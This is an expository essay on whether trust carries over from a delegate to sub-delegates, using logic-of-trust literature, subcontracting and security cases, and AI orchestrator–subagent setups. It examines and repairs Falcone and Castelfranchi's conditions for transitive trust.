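# Trust in delegated subtasks: what a principal can infer about sub-delegates it has not dealt with

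## The principal, the delegate and the agents behind the delegate

People who take on a task often pass parts of it to others. A homeowner hires a builder, and the builder brings in an electrician whom the homeowner has never met. The homeowner is the principal (the party whose goal the task serves), the builder is the delegate, and the electrician is a sub-delegate. The principal usually has some grounds for trusting the delegate, such as past work or a good reference. The problem of trust in delegated subtasks is what, if anything, the principal can conclude from those grounds about the sub-delegates. It arises in economics, law and logic, and lately in the design of AI systems that delegate work to one another.

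Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Transitivity in Trust* gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting. Mary delegates registration to Peter and the search for sponsors to Alice, and trusts each of them with their task. What can John conclude about Peter and Alice?

Falcone and Castelfranchi deny that trust is transitive. John can have good reason to trust Mary, and Mary to trust Peter, while John has no good reason to trust Peter. They do state formal conditions under which trust carries over, but to understand why conditions are needed, one has to know what they take trust to be.

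### Trust as a relation

On their account, "John trusts Mary" is incomplete, because a truster trusts a trustee with a task, in a context, and for the sake of one of the truster's goals. John may trust Mary to organise a scientific meeting but not to repair his car, or to organise the same meeting in a country where she knows nobody. The goal belongs in the definition because it gives John a stake in the result. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, hold that an agent with no goals could not trust anyone.

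The attitude consists of beliefs. John believes that Mary is competent, with the skills and know-how for the job. He believes that she is willing, meaning that she intends to do it and will keep at it even when other work is urgent. And he believes that outside conditions are good enough, for example that no strike will close the venue and that the payment system will work.

Competence and willingness vary independently, and they also differ in how far they depend on who is asking. Peter's skill at running a registration desk is much the same whoever he works for, but his willingness may depend on his relationship with Mary. They may be old friends, she may be his superior, or he may owe her a favour. None of these gives him a reason to do the work for John. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore specify whom a person is trustworthy toward, since Peter's trustworthiness toward Mary can differ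 from his trustworthiness toward John.

Trust also comes in degrees. In the 2000 paper the degree of trust is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1, each expressing how strongly the truster holds one of the beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Willingness is in turn the product of intention and persistence. The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which is convenient but often false, since people try harder at things they are good at. *Transitivity in Trust* allows any function in which raising one factor never lowers the total. The product is still useful for illustration because it shows how one weak factor drags down the total.

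A truster is willing to rely on a trustee when their trust in the trustee exceeds a threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi give 0.95 as an example of strong trust, and 0.6 against a threshold of 0.55 as an example of merely sufficient trust. They say the threshold depends on temperament, so a prudent person sets it high and a reckless one sets it low, whatever the circumstances. In the earlier paper they also consider the possible damage, so an agent may refuse even a very small chance of an intolerable loss. That version fits delegated work better, because John might accept 0.6 for printing name badges but want far more before he lets someone handle the attendees' card details.

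Here is how the numbers could fall out for John, with his threshold at 0.55. All the other figures are invented.

| John's estimate of | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary organising the meeting for John | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Peter running registration for Mary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Peter running registration for John | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

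Mary meets the threshold. Peter meets it when he works for Mary but not when he works for John, even though John's opinion of Peter's ability is unchanged.

The components of trust matter even when the total is the same. A degree of trust of 0.63 can result from an excellent Peter (0.9) and an unreliable payment system (0.7), or from a less dependable Peter in very favourable conditions. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that people may reasonably decide differently in these two cases, and that the remedies certainly differ. John can replace a payment system, but if he doubts Peter, he has to work on Peter's training or motives, or find somebody else.

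An old objection is that this analysis is a roundabout way of stating an ordinary probability. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce, where the parties simply calculate risks. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a number, but they answer that trust concerns a person, whereas risk concerns an outcome. In their example, a father who wonders whether his daughter is safe with a young man asks about the man's character before he asks for any odds. This reply is good but incomplete, because a follower of Williamson could still write each row of the table as a separate conditional probability (the chance that registration gets done if Mary asks Peter, and the chance if John does), and the arithmetic would work just as well. But John only has evidence about Peter working for Mary. To estimate the bottom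 row from that evidence, he must know which ingredients stay the same when the person asking changes, and he can't work that out from a success rate alone.

### Three things John might trust

John might trust that the meeting will succeed. He might trust that registration will get done with Mary in charge of it. Or he might trust Peter to do registration for him, without Mary's involvement. In conversation, people can describe any of these as "John trusts the people running the meeting".

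Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust *that* a result will come about, such as a successful meeting, from trust *in* an agent. A person can confidently expect a result while knowing nothing about what produces it, so John can be sure of a good meeting without having heard of Peter. The meeting can also succeed even if registration goes badly, if people queue for an hour and then enjoy the talks.

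Trusting that registration will get done under Mary's care largely means trusting Mary, because she picked Peter, told him what to do, and can see how he is getting on. Falcone and Castelfranchi give her a role of "integration and substitution", in which she combines Peter's and Alice's work and makes up for what either fails to do. Suppose Peter succeeds with probability 0.73 and Mary notices and repairs seven in ten of his failures. Registration then gets done with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.7, or about 0.92, rather than 0.73.

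Direct trust is John's own trust in Peter for the subtask, which is 0.49 in the table. Here Mary is not there to give Peter a motive or catch his mistakes. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that to trust Peter the way Mary does, John must be able to step in as she would, and he may have neither the time nor the knowledge. John can therefore, without contradiction, assign 0.92 to registration getting done this year and 0.49 to Peter doing it for him next year.

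Most errors on this subject come from starting with one of these and finishing with another. For example, John might engage Peter directly for the next meeting because this one went well. He might hear that Peter once let a stranger down and start to worry about registration, although Peter has never failed Mary and she would probably notice in time if he did. Or Mary might tell John that registration is in good hands, and he might take this as a reference for Peter when she was vouching only for herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly criticize computer scientists who estimate trust between strangers in a network by passing values along the links. These researchers use different calculations but don't specify exactly what each agent is trusting the next one to do.

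### Where the situation occurs

Subcontracting between firms is the familiar case. In November 2003 Boeing selected Vought Aircraft Industries to build two aft fuselage sections of the 787, as FlightGlobal reported. Vought then took on EADS as a subcontractor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EADS to Supply Parts to Boeing*. EADS was the parent company of Boeing's rival Airbus, and the two plane makers were in the middle of a trade dispute. Analysts attributed the choice to EADS's competence, since only a handful of companies knew how to make such parts. Its willingness to do right by Boeing was harder to judge, because its contract with Vought didn't show how it would have behaved if it had dealt with Boeing directly.

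Vought later ran into trouble on the 787. In the FlightGlobal article, its chief executive, Elmer Doty, attributed this mainly to "supply base activity", meaning Vought's own suppliers. A delegate has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits a study by Michael Pecht's team. According to the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), which summarises the study, extensive outsourcing strained Boeing's ability to maintain consistent quality and oversight across its supply base.

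Outsourced data processing has the same structure. A company gives its staff records to a payroll firm, the payroll firm stores them with a hosting provider, and the hosting provider may hire another firm for maintenance. The employees probably haven't heard of any of these three firms.

The newest case is delegation between AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools, for instance to search the web or run programs. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and gives the parts to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the company's model Claude that takes a task and returns only the result. Other developers use the same pattern. In Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, a coordinator delegates to developer, reviewer and researcher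 agents. The orchestrator is in Mary's position, and the person who typed the request is in John's.

Nowicki (2026), in *Multiagent*, describes a case much like the scientific meeting. A fictional company called Northstar wants to automate its sales proposals. A coordinating agent runs three specialists: one searches the web, one reads the company's files, and one calculates prices from fixed rules. Each has only the tools for its own part, and the coordinator assembles the proposal. A sales manager who finds the proposal convincing has learned something about the arrangement as a whole, but not necessarily whether the pricing agent would serve her well on its own.

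Castelfranchi and Falcone require only the truster to have goals and beliefs, and allow that the trustee may have none. For a subagent, the question of "willingness" is whether it will do the work as the party giving the task meant it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines trust in a delegate similarly, as belief in its capability to execute a task in line with both explicit constraints and implicit intent.

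### One current system

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents a beta service in which a developer sets up an agent that can hand work to other agents. The agent can delegate to subagents itself, read their reports and send follow-up messages. It can also write a workflow, a program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results without the first agent's direct involvement. Both methods are on by default, but the developer chooses which ones the agent may use. The agent then decides when to use them.

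The agents that receive subtasks also come in two sorts. A predefined agent is one that the developer has already created and put on a list, with its own model, instructions and tools. An inline agent is defined at the time of delegation by the orchestrator or the workflow it has written. A developer who has built and tested a predefined agent may have direct trust in it, but can't have direct trust in an inline agent, because there was nothing to test beforehand. The developer does know that an inline agent runs on the orchestrator's own model and with its tools, like a copy of the orchestrator that has read only a note about the job. That is some evidence of competence. A predefined agent may not offer the same evidence, because it can run on a different model from the orchestrator's. In one of Anthropic's sample configurations, the lead agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, while the agents that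 review code and write tests run on Claude Haiku 5.5.

According to the documentation, each subagent works in its own thread with its own history, and the developer, as principal, can list and read these threads. All the agents share one file system and one store of credentials. Subagents cannot delegate further, so the chain stops one level below the orchestrator. A workflow run starts without an approval step. A developer can instruct the agent to describe its plan and wait for a go-ahead, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces this. Permission rules cover the tools that agents use during a run, but not the start of the run, which is left to the orchestrator.

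Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, allows longer chains. A subagent can start its own subagents, and only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the user, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. By default, a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it, but Claude can choose a different model when it delegates, according to a newer version of the documentation.

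An ordinary subagent in Claude Code does not see the user's conversation. It works from a message in which Claude summarises the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general hazard that the orchestrator may compress or lose part of the context at each handover, so the subagent may receive only a partial description. This matters a good deal if trust is always about a particular task. Suppose a user asks for faster code and mentions early on that an old file format must keep working, but the orchestrator leaves this requirement out of its message. The subagent can then follow its instructions fully and well, and still break support for the old format.

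## When trust in the delegate carries over to a sub-delegate

In the simplest chain, the task stays the same from link to link. For example, John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to organise them. Even then, according to Falcone and Castelfranchi, John needs to believe that Mary is a good judge of organisers before he can trust Peter on the strength of her opinion. She may be better at organising meetings than at judging who else can organise them.

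The difference is clearer when the tasks are unrelated. Suppose X trusts Y as a doctor, and Y trusts Z as a mechanic. X has a reason to take his car to Z if he thinks Y is a good judge of mechanics, but not if he thinks she is naive about cars and often swindled, however good a doctor she is. The step from Mary to Peter looks more natural because people who do a job well can often tell who else does it well. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this reasonable but not necessary. An excellent organiser may never have had to choose another one, and she may mistake confidence for skill.

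These attitudes are usually called functional trust (trust in an agent to perform a task) and referral trust (trust in an agent to judge and report how well others perform it). *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) gives an everyday example in which David, whom Alice trusts, vouches for Bob. David's opinion is useful to Alice only if she trusts his assessment of other people.

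A recommender can be honest and still have poor judgment. Falcone and Castelfranchi raise this point against the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, whose calculus treats distrust of a recommender as the belief that the recommender consistently recommends the opposite of what they think. A doctor, for example, may sincerely recommend her mechanic but be unable to tell a good mechanic from a bad one.

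### The simple case in symbols

Let DoT(X, Y, τ) stand for X's degree of trust in Y for a task τ, and σ for the trust threshold, which all the agents share for now. Let Tw(Y, X, τ) stand for how trustworthy Y is toward X on that task, and eval(τ) for the task of judging how well others do τ. X may trust Z with τ if three conditions hold:

1. DoT(X, Y, τ) > σ. John trusts Mary to organise meetings.
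2. X believes that DoT(Y, Z, τ) > σ. John believes that Mary trusts Peter to organise them.
3. If X believes that Tw(Y, X, τ) > σ, then X also believes that Tw(Y, X, eval(τ)) > σ. If John thinks Mary a trustworthy organiser, he also thinks her a trustworthy judge of organisers.

The conclusion is that DoT(X, Z, τ) > σ. Falcone and Castelfranchi also list Mary's trust in Peter, but they add that she need not actually trust him as long as John believes she does. This is because the conclusion concerns John's attitude, which depends on his beliefs. If Peter lies about having Mary's trust, John can reason correctly and still trust someone he shouldn't.

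They leave open whether the third condition is true in general. When the tasks differ, as with the doctor and the mechanic, they replace eval(τ) with eval(τ′), the judging of the new task. John must then ask whether his reasons for trusting Mary with one task are also reasons for trusting her judgement about the other. Perhaps he trusts her to organise the meeting because she has run ten and has seen registration desks succeed and fail. That experience should help her choose someone for registration. But if he trusts her because she stays calm and works through the night, he has learned little about how well she judges other people.

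### The conditions for a delegated subtask

In the scientific meeting example, Peter receives only part of Mary's task, and completing that part achieves part of the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi set separate conditions for this case. Using τ for organising the meeting and τ₁ for registration, they conclude the following about Peter:

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| DoT(John, Mary, τ) > σ | John trusts Mary to organise the meeting. |
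| DoT(Mary, Peter, τ₁) > σ | Mary trusts Peter with registration. |
| John believes: DoT(Mary, Peter, τ₁) > σ | John believes that Mary trusts Peter with registration. |
| John believes: Tw(Peter, John, τ₁) ≥ Tw(Peter, Mary, τ₁) | John believes that Peter would be at least as trustworthy toward him as toward Mary. |
| Conclusion: DoT(John, Peter, τ₁) > σ | John trusts Peter with registration. |

For the comparison in the fourth row, it is enough that Peter is at least as trustworthy when working for John as when working for Mary. Assuming he is equally trustworthy would also work, but it would needlessly exclude cases where he works harder for John.

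Trusting Alice with the search for sponsors requires separate conditions, and John may be able to accept the conditions for one sub-delegate but not the other. If Peter charges everybody the same fee while Alice is helping out an old friend, John has a better case for trusting Peter.

### Why Peter may do less for John

The comparison is most likely to fail on Peter's willingness, since his reasons for working well may apply only to Mary. But Falcone and Castelfranchi allow that some motives transfer. If Peter runs registration desks only for the money, John can become another client. If Peter helps anyone in need out of generosity, and John has the same need as Mary, John can expect the same help. So it helps John to know why Peter works well for Mary, as well as how well he works. Even when Peter works for money, though, his motivation can depend on the client. He may take special care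 over Mary's meeting because she hires him every spring. John, who has only one meeting to offer, could pay the same fee and get less attention.

Mary's trust may make Peter more reliable. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention that being relied on can increase a person's commitment, pride, effort, attention and study, so her trust may improve Peter's ability as well as his willingness. Mary may count on this effect when she chooses him. Suppose that Peter's willingness is 0.60 toward a stranger and that Mary's confidence raises it to 0.90. Her estimate of 0.90 is then accurate, but only when Peter works for her. John could know that Mary is a good judge and is right about Peter, and still have no reason to expect 0.90 when Peter works for him.

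Mary's role in combining and repairing the work creates a similar difficulty, because the parts of a task may depend on each other. If Alice promises a sponsor twenty free places, for example, somebody has to make sure that Peter's registration form accepts them. Mary knows about the promise and the form, but if John engages Peter and Alice directly, he has to notice the problem himself.

How much this matters depends on what Mary's trust in Peter covers. If she based her figure of 0.73 on his unaided work, John can use it even if he couldn't repair anything. But if she reached it knowing that she would sit at the next desk and answer Peter's questions, John would have to offer the same help to get the same quality of work from Peter.

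Falcone and Castelfranchi make this explicit in another version of their paper, published in the AAMAS workshop proceedings *The Thirteenth International Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (2010). They replace the comparison with two beliefs that John must hold: that Peter's history with Mary is not essential to Peter's performance, and that John could make up for Peter's deficiencies as well as Mary could.

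The belief about repair is a useful addition, since a comparison of Peter's trustworthiness can easily miss how much Mary contributes. The belief about history is a poorer test than the comparison. Peter may need no history with Mary to work well for her, but work badly for John because of an old quarrel with him. Or he may work well for Mary only because they are old friends, but work just as well for John because they are brothers. The comparison gives the right answer in both cases.

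### The missing condition

The simple case requires Mary to be a good judge of Peter, but neither version of the subtask case does. The argument about subtasks fails without such a condition.

Suppose Mary trusts Peter with registration at 0.73, and John knows this. John has watched Peter run registration at two other events and trusts him with it at only 0.30, whoever the work is for. He thinks Mary overrates Peter because Peter is charming. John still trusts Mary with the meeting, at 0.81, because he expects her to stay up and redo whatever Peter gets wrong. The trust threshold is 0.55 for everyone.

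All the conditions in the table hold. John's trust in Mary and Mary's trust in Peter both exceed the threshold, John knows what Mary thinks, and Peter is as trustworthy toward John as toward Mary (0.30 toward each). But John's trust in Peter is 0.30, well below the threshold, so the conclusion is false.

The argument fails because Mary's opinion of Peter, DoT(Mary, Peter, τ₁), is not the same as how trustworthy Peter really is toward her, Tw(Peter, Mary, τ₁). John believes that Mary has a high opinion of Peter and that Peter would serve him no worse than he serves her. But if Peter serves Mary badly, he could serve John just as badly.

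One might object that the example gives John too much information, since the problem concerns sub-delegates he hasn't dealt with. Suppose instead he has never seen Peter at work, but still thinks Mary chooses people by how well they talk. Her choice then gives him no reason to expect more of Peter than of any other good talker, even if Peter turns out to be excellent.

The omission looks like an oversight, because Falcone and Castelfranchi assume elsewhere that the delegate is a good judge. When they argue that willingness may fail to transfer, they suppose in passing that Y evaluates Z's competence well, and they suppose the same when they discuss how trust affects the trustee. In the AAMAS version they also require good judgement for direct trust, because somebody who has often misjudged people in some field can't rely on their own favourable impression of one more person. By the same reasoning,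 John should prefer his own 0.30 to Mary's 0.73 only if he has reason to think he is the better judge.

### A repaired argument

John's trust in Mary's judgement and Mary's trust in Peter can each exceed the threshold and still be too weak in combination. Copying the condition from the simple case, and requiring Mary's trustworthiness as a judge of registration to exceed the threshold, is therefore not quite enough. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017) models how networked devices can infer trust through intermediaries. If John trusts Mary's judgement at 0.6 and Mary trusts Peter at 0.6, the model's rule for combining them gives 0.52, which is below a threshold of 0.55. Falcone and Castelfranchi's simple case has the same weakness if we read its degrees of trust as probabilities.

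A set of conditions that does support the conclusion is this:

1. John believes that DoT(Mary, Peter, τ₁) > σ. He believes that Mary trusts Peter with registration.
2. John believes that if DoT(Mary, Peter, τ₁) > σ, then Tw(Peter, Mary, τ₁) > σ. He thinks Mary a good enough judge that, when she trusts someone with registration, that person really is trustworthy enough toward her.
3. John believes that Tw(Peter, John, τ₁) ≥ Tw(Peter, Mary, τ₁). He thinks that Peter would be at least as trustworthy toward him as toward Mary, taking into account the help that each of them could give.

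From the first two beliefs, John can conclude that Peter's trustworthiness toward Mary exceeds σ. With the third, he can conclude that Peter's trustworthiness toward John himself also exceeds σ. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, this is the condition for John to trust Peter with registration.

In these conditions σ has to be John's own threshold for registration. Falcone and Castelfranchi assume one threshold for all agents in the subtask case, which they say is possible for artificial agents because they can all have the same intrinsic characteristics. People differ more, and Mary has a good reason to accept a lower figure than John would, since she will be there to catch mistakes. If she accepts 0.50 and John requires 0.70, he needs to know roughly how much she trusts Peter, not just that she does.

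Mary's judgement must also cover the whole subtask. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* calls this requirement conservative transitivity, and describes each task by a set of characteristics. A device can infer trust in a third device through an intermediary only if every characteristic of the new task belongs both to the task on which it trusts the intermediary and to the task on which the intermediary trusts the third device. Mary may have seen Peter answer emails and print badges at earlier meetings. If registration now includes taking card payments, her good opinion of him doesn't cover that part of the job, which could do the most harm.

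The conditions no longer include John's trust in Mary as an organiser. That trust can still support the second condition, if John reasons that a good organiser will recognise a good registrar. But John could also trust Peter if he thought Mary hopeless at running meetings and excellent at picking assistants, because his trust in Peter depends on her judgement of him. Her own performance matters only as evidence of that judgement.

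All three conditions in the repaired argument concern John's beliefs, so they don't guarantee that Peter is trustworthy. Mary can be a good judge and still be wrong about Peter, in which case John's trust in him is reasonable but mistaken. The conclusion that Peter is trustworthy follows only if John's beliefs are also true.

### To whom Peter made his promise

Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust as one agent's expectation, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that another will keep a promise. Each promise has a promiser, a promisee and a content, and an agent can trust someone to keep one kind of promise but not another. An agent is automatically responsible only for its own behaviour.

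Suppose Mary promised John a meeting, and Peter promised Mary a working registration desk. This doesn't mean Peter has promised John anything, because promises are not transitive. John can form an expectation about a promise Peter might make to him one day, but Peter's promise to Mary doesn't determine how he would keep a promise to John.

Bergstra and Burgess also forbid a promise that would oblige another autonomous agent to act as though it had made a promise itself, because such a promise has no influence on that agent. Mary therefore can't make a promise to John on Peter's behalf. She can promise that registration will be ready if Peter does his part, and this conditional promise becomes unconditional if she also promises that his part will be done. Since she doesn't control Peter, she can safely promise that only if she has a way to get the work done without him, such as doing it herself.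 Peter could promise Mary that he will do the work for John's benefit, but he would still have made that promise to Mary.

These differences are easy to miss in everyday speech. "I trust my computer to give the right answer" may express trust in the machine, or trust in the software company to make the machine work properly. Bergstra and Burgess represent the two meanings as expectations about different promises. A user who means to express trust in the company depends on it much as John depends on Mary.

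They reject the general rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A should trust C to keep promises to A, because the rule passes on no evidence about anyone's reliability. They find a narrower rule less problematic. Under this rule, if John trusts Mary to inform him about her relations with Peter, and Mary trusts Peter to keep his promise to her, then John trusts Peter to keep his promise *to Mary*. In the running example, this would support John's estimate of 0.73 for Peter working for Mary but leave John's estimate for Peter working for John at 0.49.

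This result is close to what John gets from the first two repaired conditions without the third. The narrower rule needs a similar repair, because Mary can keep her promise to inform John, and honestly tell him that she expects Peter to deliver, but still be wrong about Peter. Bergstra and Burgess come close to this point in discussing trust that one agent borrows from another. They hold that the borrower must evaluate the reliability of the source, and that no agent has to accept a borrowed valuation.

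### Alfano's case for transitivity

The philosopher Mark Alfano holds that trust is transitive when it works as it should. His paper *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* first distinguishes trust from reliance. An airline passenger relies on the pilot, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane, so the passenger relies on the ground crew, whether she knows it or not. Similarly, if John relies on Mary and Mary relies on Peter, then John relies on Peter, at least for anything Mary couldn't put right if Peter failed.

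Trust depends on what goes on in the truster's mind, so it doesn't pass down a chain automatically. Alfano accepts that people can trust someone who trusts a person they distrust, but he thinks something has then gone wrong. Suppose John gives Mary a task and she subcontracts part of it to someone he distrusts. When John finds out, he will most likely stop trusting Mary, at least on this occasion, and he may conclude that she has poor judgement about whom to trust.

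The example shows that John's attitudes can fit together badly, but not which one he should change. He might come to trust the subcontractor because Mary does. He might instead, as Alfano expects, stop trusting Mary, or he could persuade her that she has made a mistake. Falcone and Castelfranchi ask when John may trust the subcontractor because Mary does, and the claim that his attitudes ought to agree doesn't answer that question.

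The subcontracting example also involves open distrust, whereas John usually has no opinion of a sub-delegate he has never met. The example supports only the plausible claim that Mary shouldn't give John's work to people he distrusts. Full transitivity needs the much less plausible claim that his trust in Mary is defective until he positively trusts everyone she engages.

The two sides also mean different things by trust. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, John can trust Mary to organise a meeting even if he thinks she is a poor judge of character, as long as he expects the meeting to succeed. In Alfano's *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, trusting someone with something you value means relying on their competence, goodwill and good sense, including their good sense in dealing with others. Alfano wouldn't give his car keys to someone likely to lend them to a person he distrusts. If John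 trusted Mary in this fuller sense, he would already believe something close to the second repaired condition, so his trust would extend to Peter more easily.

The third condition is easiest to meet in what Alfano calls communities of trust, such as sports teams, scientific collaborations and happy families. Their members know one another, wish one another well and care about the same thing. He treats transitivity as an ideal that few communities live up to, and those that do tend to have three to fifteen members. If John, Mary and Peter sat on a small conference committee, Peter would have his own reasons for doing right by John, and John would probably know what they were. A homeowner doesn't know what reasons the electrician brought in by the builder has for doing the job well.

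## What changes when the principal knows the task was passed on

To trust Peter, John needs beliefs about him, so he must first know that Peter exists. In the scientific meeting example, John knows that Mary delegated registration to Peter and that she trusts him with it. Many principals know less. A homeowner, for example, may assume that the builder does the wiring himself, or may know that an electrician is coming but not which one.

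### Four states of knowledge

If John doesn't know that Mary has delegated anything, he can't infer anything about Peter, and he will probably misjudge Mary. When registration runs smoothly, he credits her with Peter's work, and next year he may ask her to run a registration desk alone, which she has never done. He can still be right to expect the meeting to succeed. If Mary has organised ten good meetings with Peter at the desk, that record is a fair guide to an eleventh with both of them. But John doesn't realise that the meeting's success depends on Peter being free that week.

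John may instead know that Mary uses helpers, but not who they are. He can then form an expectation about whoever she picks, based on her judgement and the people available to her. Online shoppers are often in this position. Christianson's *Living in an Impossible World* (2013) gives the example of buying an e-book. The vendor may not own the digital rights or host the website. A payment service handles the money, and another company runs the network that delivers the file.

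If John doesn't know who the sub-delegates are, he can't tell whether two arrangements depend on the same one. Suppose he hires a second firm to take over if Mary's registration desk fails, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if every failure comes from a payment company that both use, they will fail together one time in ten, and the second firm adds no protection.

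Once John knows that Peter is doing the work, he can look for his own evidence about Peter, for instance by asking people who have employed him. He can also use what he knows about Peter to assess Mary. Her choice is evidence of good judgement if John already has good reason to think well of Peter, and of poor judgement if he has seen Peter badly mismanage two registration desks. He shouldn't assume that she trusts Peter just because she gave him the job. She may have had nobody else, or she may be planning to redo the work.

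A principal who knows a sub-delegate's name may still not know who it is. Christianson points out that someone can trust an agent under one name and distrust it under another, without realising that both names belong to the same agent. This is a particular problem online, where an agent with a bad record can easily come back under a new name.

John is best informed when he also knows what Mary asked Peter to do, what she pays him, and whether she checks the result. These details help John judge whether Peter would do as well for him as for Mary. He can also learn something about Mary from them, such as whether she passed on all of his requirements and left herself time to correct mistakes.

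But the terms don't always reveal the motive. In another of Christianson's examples, a man honestly recommends his garage to a friend because he has had excellent service there. He is right to trust the mechanic, but his invoices wouldn't show that she takes such good care of his car because she would like to go out with him. She has no such reason to favor the friend, who gets a worse deal.

Precautions can be equally hard to interpret. Suppose a bank's safe opens only when two employees use different keys. The bank may distrust its managers, or it may want to protect them, since robbers have less reason to take a manager's family hostage if she can't open the safe alone. Similarly, if Mary has two people count the registration money, John can't conclude that she distrusts Peter.

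### Trust added without the principal's consent

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, use the term "unintensional transitivity" for cases where B can effectively add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. A trust assumption is something a person must take for granted about someone else before relying on a system. They argue that we don't have to accept this kind of transitivity. It makes confining trust to chosen parties very hard, and the supposed proofs of it typically rest on logical assumptions that few people would want to make.

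Christianson develops both points in his 2013 paper, where he calls the phenomenon promiscuous transitivity. In computer security, people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, so each trust assumption exposes them to a risk, and they are better off making fewer. If trust passed along automatically, John couldn't control his risks or even list them. Mary could decide to trust Rob, whom John believes to be an attacker. John would then be trusting Rob too, and might not find out until it was too late.

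The number of parties that a principal must trust can grow quickly. Suppose Edwina wants to send encrypted messages to George, whom she has never met, and needs his public key. Certification authorities, arranged in a hierarchy, vouch for such keys. Edwina's authority doesn't know George's key, so it asks the authority above it, which asks the authority on George's side. Edwina therefore has to assume that the top authority trusts those below it and that they trust it. Christianson concludes that all the authorities in the hierarchy must trust one another and every client must trust all of them, which he considers hopelessly risky.

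Some computer security teachers present the transitivity of trust as a fact. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. On that view, a network of trust is only as secure as its least secure member.

The disagreement is partly about the word "trust". If it means only that C's failure could hurt A, the slide is often right, and John's ignorance of Peter doesn't protect him. Alfano calls this reliance, and Christianson agrees that it passes down the chain. He adds that reliance need not be risky, because the person at the top may be able to check the result. For example, a certifier may approve a company's software based on tests that a colleague ran. If the tests are public and the company has the skill, it can repeat them without knowing that the colleague exists.

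John doesn't have to think well of Peter just because Mary chose him, but withholding his good opinion won't make John any safer. For that, he needs a limit on the damage Peter can do or a way to check Peter's work.

### An argument for transitivity that fails

Christianson also constructs an argument for transitivity to find out where it goes wrong. In his model, John trusts Mary about a statement X if he would believe X when he believes that she says it. This trust can have two parts, honesty and competence. John trusts Mary's honesty if, when he believes that she says X, he believes that she believes it. He trusts her competence if, when he believes that she believes X, he believes it too.

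Suppose John trusts both Mary's honesty and her competence, and believes that she trusts Peter. Peter now tells John that X is true. The argument runs:

1. If Mary knew what John knows about Peter's statement, she would believe that Peter says X.
2. Mary trusts Peter about X, so she would believe X.
3. John trusts Mary's competence, so he should accept what she would believe if she had the facts.
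4. John should therefore believe X because Peter says it, which means that John trusts Peter.

The argument never uses the assumption that Mary is honest. It would work just as well if she were a liar, which suggests it contains a mistake.

In Christianson's counterexample (names changed here), Peter holds the back-up copy of Mary's secret key and is about to lose power for good while she is offline. He could broadcast the key so that she can still get it, or destroy it so that nobody else can. Mary's security policy, which Peter knows but John doesn't, determines which Peter should do. Peter asks John to tell Mary that her key is a certain string of characters. John believes him, but Mary knows that this message means Peter has destroyed the key.

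Peter has served Mary faithfully and deceived John. Step 1 is mistaken because John knows what Peter said to him but can't infer from that what Mary would take Peter to be saying to her. Mary hasn't betrayed John's trust, since she hasn't told him anything. Christianson suggests a narrower definition, on which trusting Mary means believing what she says to John himself. To rely on what she says to other people, he must separately assume that she would say the same to him.

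John knows throughout that Mary trusts Peter, so knowing about the relationship is not enough for trust to carry over. The example is about believing statements, so it applies to Peter's reports about a registration desk but doesn't show whether he can run one. Suppose Peter and Mary have agreed that "ready" means the form is online and that Mary will test the payments herself. If Peter then tells John that registration is "ready", John could easily think that the payments already work.

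### Concealed and injected delegations

A principal can also be mistaken about who is in the chain. Delegation certificates are signed messages in which one party gives another a permission. An attacker who can't forge signatures may still be able to conceal some certificates and inject others, which is called delegation subterfuge. *Non-interference analysis of delegation subterfuge in distributed authorization systems* examines these certificates using non-interference analysis, a formal method for finding what one party's hidden actions can change for another.

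In the paper's example, Reese resells rooms for two hotels, which belong to Harry and Mike. She has guaranteed Harry $50 for a room and must make up the difference if she sells it for less. She is willing to go down to $40 for a room at Harry's hotel and $10 for one at Mike's. The attack goes as follows:

1. Harry sends Reese a certificate that lets her resell a particular room.
2. Mike intercepts it and sends his own certificate with the same room description, so Reese thinks the room is in his hotel.
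3. Mike's accomplice Eve books the room for $20, and Reese gives her a certificate for it.
4. Eve presents Reese's certificate to Harry, together with Harry's original certificate, which Mike has passed to her.

Every signature is genuine, and the two certificates form a valid chain from Harry to Eve. Eve gets Harry's room for $20, and Reese owes him $30.

Reese followed her pricing rule as far as she could see. The rule held for the certificates in front of her, but not for the full set, which included the one that Mike had concealed. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test. Let g be the set of delegations that Reese sees, and h any other set that would look the same to her. Without a reliable connection to the hotels, she can be certain only of the delegations she made herself, so h can be any set in which those are unchanged. The two standards are:

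| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe delegation | Reese's policy holds in every g that her system can reach. |
| Secure delegation | For every g that her system can reach, the policy also holds in every h that she can't distinguish from g. |

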